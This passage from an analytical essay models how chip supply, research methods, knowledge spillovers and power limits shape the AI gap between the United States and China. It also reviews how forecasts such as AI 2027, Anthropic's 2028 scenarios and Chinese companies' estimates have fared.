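The policy does not act directly on the supply of chips, but it eventually widens the gap in chips as well as in methods. With weak spillovers, the chip gap first narrows to 5.9-fold after a little over two years, and it takes nearly seven years to return to sevenfold. Anyone who judged the policy by chip counts alone would at first conclude that the follower was catching up. The gap in methods is an earlier warning sign, since it reaches 2.6-fold within a year.

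*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists both export controls and the crackdown on distillation as pressures on Chinese developers. In this model, export controls lower δ because they make it harder for the follower to rebuild its share of the chips. Suppose they lower δ to 0.15.

| | Spillovers 0.6 | Spillovers 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.25 | Gap halves every 8.4 years | Gap doubles every 24 years |
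| δ = 0.15 | Gap stays constant | Gap doubles every 7.4 years |

The two policies reinforce each other, so testing them one at a time would miss most of their effect. The follower can also respond by expanding its own capacity, which here means a higher δ. Raising δ from 0.25 to just over 0.30 would stop the lead from growing after spillovers are lost.

### When power sets the limit

Next, let power fix the ratio of usable compute at seven, so that u = ln 7 however many chips either country buys. The first equation becomes

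da/dt = −κa + γ ln 7

The chip gap has dropped out. Better methods still help the leader buy more chips, but it cannot switch them on, and the loop is broken. With κ at 0.4, the gap in methods settles at

a = 0.3 × 1.95 / 0.4 = 1.46

which is a factor of about 4.3. According to the second equation, the leader ends up owning ten times as many chips as the follower while using only seven times as much compute. Few companies would keep buying chips on those terms, so ω would probably fall too.

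The power limit doesn't help the follower at first. After five years, the gap in methods is 3.9-fold, compared with 3.6-fold when power is ample, because the limit also prevents the early narrowing in usable compute. The limit helps the follower later, when the gap would otherwise have kept growing.

A power limit that a leader can partly get around, for example by buying more efficient chips, has much the same effect as a strict one. If a fifth of any further lead in chips becomes usable compute, the gap in methods settles at 4.6-fold, compared with 4.3-fold under a strict limit. The lead grows without end only if more than about 83% becomes usable compute.

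Fixing u also assumes that the two countries' usable compute grows at the same rate. Yew and Wen (2026) suggest in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* that China's electricity boom could help it narrow the gap. In this model, China would also need enough chips to use the extra power. If it had them, and the ratio of usable compute fell from seven to 3.5, the gap in methods would settle at about 2.6-fold.

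Finally, suppose that revenue also pays for power. The loop returns, but each round now includes the time it takes to build power stations and connect them. If usable compute responds to a lead in methods after a wait of τ years, and the coefficients are otherwise the same as for chips, the growth rate satisfies

(g + κ)(g + δ) = γω × e^(−gτ)

| Wait for new power | Time for the gap to double (κ = 0.4) |
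|---|---|
| None | 24 years |
| 5 years | 43 years |
| 10 years | 62 years |

A gas turbine takes roughly five years to obtain, and a grid connection can take up to ten. These delays slow the lead's growth but never reverse it, because g is zero at the boundary between a growing and a closing gap, so the last factor equals 1 and τ has no effect. Building power stations faster therefore lets a leader widen its lead sooner, but cannot by itself turn a closing gap into a growing one.

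### What the form decides

Some of these results hold for any positive coefficients. Linking methods to chips always makes a gap close more slowly than either part would alone, and a limit that fixes usable compute always breaks the loop.

The way a growing lead behaves also comes from the form of the equations. They are linear in logarithms, so if R is the leader's level divided by the follower's, a growing lead eventually follows

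dR/dt = g × R × ln R

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses an equation of this form as an example of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite at a finite date. If the logarithm is raised to any power above 1, growth does become infinite at a finite date. Many models of AI research use a simple power of A instead, and in those models any growth faster than exponential does too. A modeller can therefore settle whether a lead becomes infinite by choosing an equation, and nobody has the data to say which equation is right.

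Ord also confirms that a fixed delay in the loop, such as the time it takes to build a power station, rules out infinite growth at a finite date.

The prediction that a gap closes completely also depends on the form of the equations, which have no constant term pushing the gap wider or narrower. When the leader has seven times as many chips and methods 2.1 times as good, the equations imply that the chip gap should be shrinking. But Epoch AI finds that Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute has fallen over time. Export controls are one likely reason, since they limit Chinese purchases however good Chinese methods are. Adding a constant term of about 0.2 a year to the second equation would keep the chip gap near sevenfold indefinitely, even with strong spillovers.

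### What the numbers decide

Whether the lead grows depends on the parameter values, and in the weak-spillover case the condition for growth is only narrowly met. Setting γ to 0.3 and diminishing returns to 0.2 implies a λ/β of 1.5 in the Jones law, above the value of about 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use. If λ/β is 1 and γ is unchanged, diminishing returns contribute 0.3 and κ becomes 0.5. The products are then 0.125 and 0.12, so the gap closes, but takes about a century to halve.

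A lower γ would also reverse the result, and is plausible given Barnett's catalogue of past discoveries. With γ at 0.2 and κ at 0.4, the gap closes.

Faster progress has the opposite effect. Under the Jones law, a given shortage of compute slows innovation by a given percentage, which means more lost progress when methods are improving quickly. γ and the contribution from diminishing returns therefore both rise in proportion to the logarithmic growth rate of methods. If the values above describe threefold progress a year and spillovers stay at 0.6, the lead starts to grow once methods improve more than about 10.5-fold a year. Ho's guess of tenfold is just below that threshold, and some of the estimates that *The Closing Window* cites are far above it.

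### Which coefficient to measure first

A 10% increase in κ or δ has about the same effect on the balance between the products as a 10% fall in γ or ω. ω is therefore the best one to measure first, because it has the widest proportional uncertainty. Sytsma's range for ω, the response of hardware to income, runs from 0.003 to 0.1, and the correction in the previous section suggested about 0.5. The highest of these values is more than 150 times the lowest, while the highest value for δ is less than four times the lowest.

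With weak spillovers, the lead grows only if ω is above 0.33. If ω is really 0.1, the gap halves about every five years even after the crackdown. A policy of secrecy would then slow the follower's catch-up but not widen the lead.

Measuring how spending responds to better AI would help to pin down both ω and δ. Leave chip design aside, and suppose that a country with 1% more effective compute spends v% more on chips, and that yearly purchases equal a fraction q of the existing stock. Then

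ω = q × v

δ = q × (1 − v)

With these in the stability condition, q cancels, and the lead grows if

v > κ / (κ + γ)

The threshold is 0.73 with strong spillovers and 0.57 with weak ones. The values of ω and δ used here imply a v of 0.62, between the two. How quickly countries replace and expand their chips affects how soon the result appears but not its direction.

Without spillovers, the threshold for a growing lead is β / (λ + β), which is also the threshold above which methods and chips accelerate together in a single economy. Spillovers raise only the first threshold, so two countries could both be accelerating while the gap between them closes.

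Cunningham and colleagues find little direct evidence on how much economic output rises with AI capability. They say that AI companies fund their spending more from outside investment than from revenue, and suggest studying how a company's cost of raising money changes as its models improve. Researchers modeling national competition would need separate estimates for each country, because an extra dollar probably buys less computing power under export controls.

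## How have forecasts of the gap between the United States and China fared?

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that later built the AI Futures Model, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which China stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028. A companion essay, *Why America Wins*, gives compute as the main reason.

The group estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China had 15%. It expected this fivefold ratio to last through 2027, even with smuggling and growing Chinese production. It assumed that methods leak too easily for either country to get far ahead, and that China's many researchers could not make up for its shortage of chips. In the group's own modelling, having 1,000 times as many top researchers speeds up progress only 25-fold. China has more electricity, but the group thought American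 developers would find enough to run their chips through 2028.

A fivefold lead in chips would normally mean a lag of more than eight months, rather than three to six, if effective compute grows tenfold a year and both sides have equally good methods. The group arrived at the shorter lag by assuming that China would start pooling its chips in 2026 into one national effort with 10% of the world's AI compute, while the leading American company had 15–20%. That company would then have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese effort, which amounts to a lead of two to four months.

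Most estimates put the lag in late 2026 at four to nine months, which overlaps with the forecast but tends to be longer. The forecast's assumptions were less accurate. Later counts put the American lead in chips at seven- to fourteenfold, and China's best-known models still come from separate companies such as Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek. With those corrections, the same arithmetic gives a lag of ten to fourteen months, so something the group underrated, perhaps distillation, must have shortened the actual lag. A forecast of no change would have been at least as accurate, since Epoch AI puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months.

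### How the group graded itself

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, although compute had grown mostly on schedule. The leading American companies were within two months of one another, whereas the scenario had put the others three to nine months behind the leader. The group did not grade its forecast of the gap with China.

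The slower pace matters because the forecast of an American lead depends on when AI-led research takes off. The AI Futures Project expected China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips by the early 2030s, or by the late 2030s if the United States strictly enforced its controls. If AI-led research took off only in the 2030s, China would be in a strong position, with plenty of electric power and a much smaller chip shortage.

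*AI 2027* put that takeoff in 2027. At 65% of the pace, it would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 if compute and staff grow more slowly. The later end is close to the period that favours China. The AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts earlier again. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date for AI that can take over a company's coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update by the AI Futures Project (2026) shortened the timelines slightly more. By the essay's reasoning, shorter timelines improve America's chances, but the evidence for them is itself a forecast.

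### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, makes two forecasts that depend on American policy. If Washington closes the loopholes in its chip controls and stops distillation, American models will be 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and their lead will be growing. If it does not, Chinese models will be only a few months behind.

The company grants that China has talented researchers and cheap, abundant energy, but thinks neither is enough without chips. It cites a projection that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and an estimate that tighter restrictions would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. It also expects the country with more chips to run more experiments and so develop better algorithms. AI that does research would strengthen this effect.

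If both countries have equally good methods, an 11-fold lead in compute is worth about a year, the bottom of Anthropic's range. For the lead to reach 24 months, American methods would have to be about nine times as good as Chinese ones. That is possible if spillovers are weak, but it is well beyond the two- to fourfold gap in the earlier examples.

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from the policies it recommends. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticises the company for making confident claims without evidence and ignoring contrary evidence. Anthropic's forecasts are also hard to refute. If the lag in 2028 were nine months, which is between its two scenarios, Anthropic could reasonably say that the US government had adopted only half of the policies.

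### Forecasts from Chinese companies

In October 2026, DeepSeek researchers estimated internally that losing all access to distillation could increase their lag from between three and six months to nine months, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The forecast is unusually useful because it varies only one factor. In the spillover equation, ending all spillovers widens a settled gap in methods by about six months a year, so the extra three to six months of lag would take between six months and a year to appear.

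Anyone who checks the forecast will have to use DeepSeek's own measure of the gap. In its technical paper on V4, DeepSeek estimated that the model was three to six months behind, according to CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank. CAISI put the same model about eight months behind, so a later result of nine months on CAISI's tests would be almost no change.

Moonshot forecasts that losing access to chips abroad would at least double the time between its major releases, The Business Times reports. The company has already cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The News International. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so its successor would not be due until January 2027 even on the usual six-month schedule.

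Z.ai is already behind schedule with GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the delay was partly because of better safeguards against distillation, and that the new rule on rented chips could push the launch to early 2027 or later. Chinese chips may not replace the rented ones quickly. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

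### Predictions that China will draw level

State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese laboratory will overtake its American rivals on a major leaderboard. It cites Stanford's finding that the performance gap has effectively closed, and notes that Chinese models rank in the top five. Extending a trend in test scores like this assumes that whatever narrowed the gap, whether chips, methods or copying, will continue to do so.

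In July, Kimi K3 came close to matching the best American models. According to the newsletter Interconnects, it led in front-end coding and ranked third on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, and the American lead had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5 months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But *On Kimi K3*, by thezvi, points out that K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, which means that China's progress had not sped up on that measure.

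Chinese commentators also disagree about the size of the gap. On October 9, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. Two months later, Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that no Chinese model was left in Artificial Analysis's top ten. The highest-ranked Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth.

| Measure | Earlier gap | Later gap | Source |
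|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's capabilities index | 2 points (July 2025) | 9 points (November 2025) | Epoch AI |
| UK AI Security Institute, open models | 6–10 months (most of 2025) | 4–7 months (2026) | NDTV |
| Artificial Analysis's index | 4 points (January 2026) | 18 points (December 2026) | Huxiu |

The first row compares each country's best score among the models Epoch AI lists. China's best score stayed at about 145 from July to November 2025, while America's rose from 147 to 154. Individual scores are uncertain by three points or more.

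Part of the jump in the last row comes from a change in the test. The new version of the index gives 60% of the weight to unpublished questions and 55% to complex tasks for AI agents, both of which put Chinese models at a disadvantage. The gap then grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. The change in the test does not explain that growth, but a single month is weak evidence of a trend when laboratories release major models every few months and the next Chinese ones are late.

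The prediction that a Chinese model would lead has come true for front-end coding but not for the overall index, where it looks further from coming true in December 2026 than it did in July.

### Why a correct forecast proves little

Suppose a forecaster predicts that the gap will narrow, and it does. In the spillover equation, da/dt = b − κa, take the settled gap with b at 0.584 and κ at 0.8, at which the leader's methods are 2.1 times as good as the follower's. A year later they are only 1.7 times as good. Any of these changes would produce that result:

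- Spillovers get stronger, perhaps because distillation becomes easier, and κ rises to 1.23.
- A shortage of chips makes the follower more inventive. Its own research advances about 50% faster, which lowers b to 0.32.
- The leader slows down. Its methods improve 2.3-fold a year instead of threefold, which also lowers b to 0.32.

Someone who believed in induced innovation would have made the right forecast even if the result was due entirely to distillation. The gap alone cannot show which explanation is right, because the equation contains only the difference between the two countries' own rates of innovation, and a faster follower changes that difference in the same way as a slower leader. The table adds two observations that help distinguish the explanations.

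| Cause of the narrowing | Leader's methods better by | Follower behind by | Leader's methods better by, one year after spillovers end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger spillovers | 1.7-fold | 6 months | 3.1-fold |
| More inventive follower | 1.7-fold | 6 months | 2.4-fold |
| Slower leader | 1.7-fold | 8 months | 2.4-fold |

When the leader slows down, its lead in months hardly changes even as the gap in methods shrinks, because the same amount of progress takes longer. Tracking the leader's own scores on a fixed set of tests would be even simpler.

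A lag in months can also be misleading, because it gets shorter when the leader gains points faster, even if the follower is no closer in points. In November 2025 the best Chinese model was 9 points behind on Epoch AI's index, at a level that an American model had passed seven months earlier. Since January 2026 the best open models, most of them Chinese, have been 8 points behind on average, which is nearly the same gap, but Epoch AI puts their average lag at only four months.

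Distinguishing copying from invention would require cutting spillovers while leaving chips unchanged, as in the last column. The gap would then reopen to about threefold within a year if copying had narrowed it, but more slowly if the follower's own inventions had. The values 3.1 and 2.4 could in principle be distinguished, but present estimates of A are not accurate enough to do so with confidence.

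### A test with too many changes

The United States is now restricting Chinese access to both chips and American AI models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the government and American AI companies clamping down together. The rule of November 19 covers rented clusters equivalent to roughly 750 or more H100s, according to The News International. Anthropic said in September that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation.

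American research may be speeding up at the same time. CFR's article on DeepSeek V4 already suggested that the gap might be widening because American companies use AI to develop their next models. Huxiu reports that the average OpenAI researcher's daily use of AI agents has risen from half a working day's worth to 5.7 days' worth. If China is further behind in late 2027, the result will fit predictions based on lost chips, lost distillation or faster American research.

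The chip rule had been in force for less than three weeks when Huxiu reported the 18-point gap, too short a time to have held back the models in the ranking. Comparing how fast Chinese companies improve may help separate the effect of losing chips from the effect of losing spillovers. Companies that train on chips at home but used to distil American models have lost only the spillovers, and those that rented chips abroad and did little distillation have lost only the chips. Researchers would first need to find out which companies belong to each group.

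Comparing how long Chinese models take to match different skills could also help show whether their progress comes mostly from copying or from Chinese research. Developers cannot distil a model they cannot query, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. If copying explains most of the progress, Chinese models should take longer to match the abilities of such withheld models than those of models on public sale. The delays should be similar for skills of similar difficulty if Chinese research explains it.

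Prices are weaker evidence of induced innovation. If a country had learned to do more with fewer chips, it should be able to sell AI work cheaply. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scores 42 on Artificial Analysis's index and costs $5.08 a task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 and costs $1.01, according to Huxiu. Compute costs around 60% more in China, according to the AI Futures Project's essay. That is not enough to explain a fivefold difference in price, though China's compute shortage may have worsened since the essay was published, and companies' profit margins differ.

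tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, returning researchers and the use of American models. They want to know what would happen to the gap if American companies deliberately slowed down. If most Chinese progress is homegrown, China would catch up and could go past. If most of it comes from the United States, it would slow down too as it ran out of things to copy. A real American slowdown would settle the question, but only after Washington and the companies had taken the risk.
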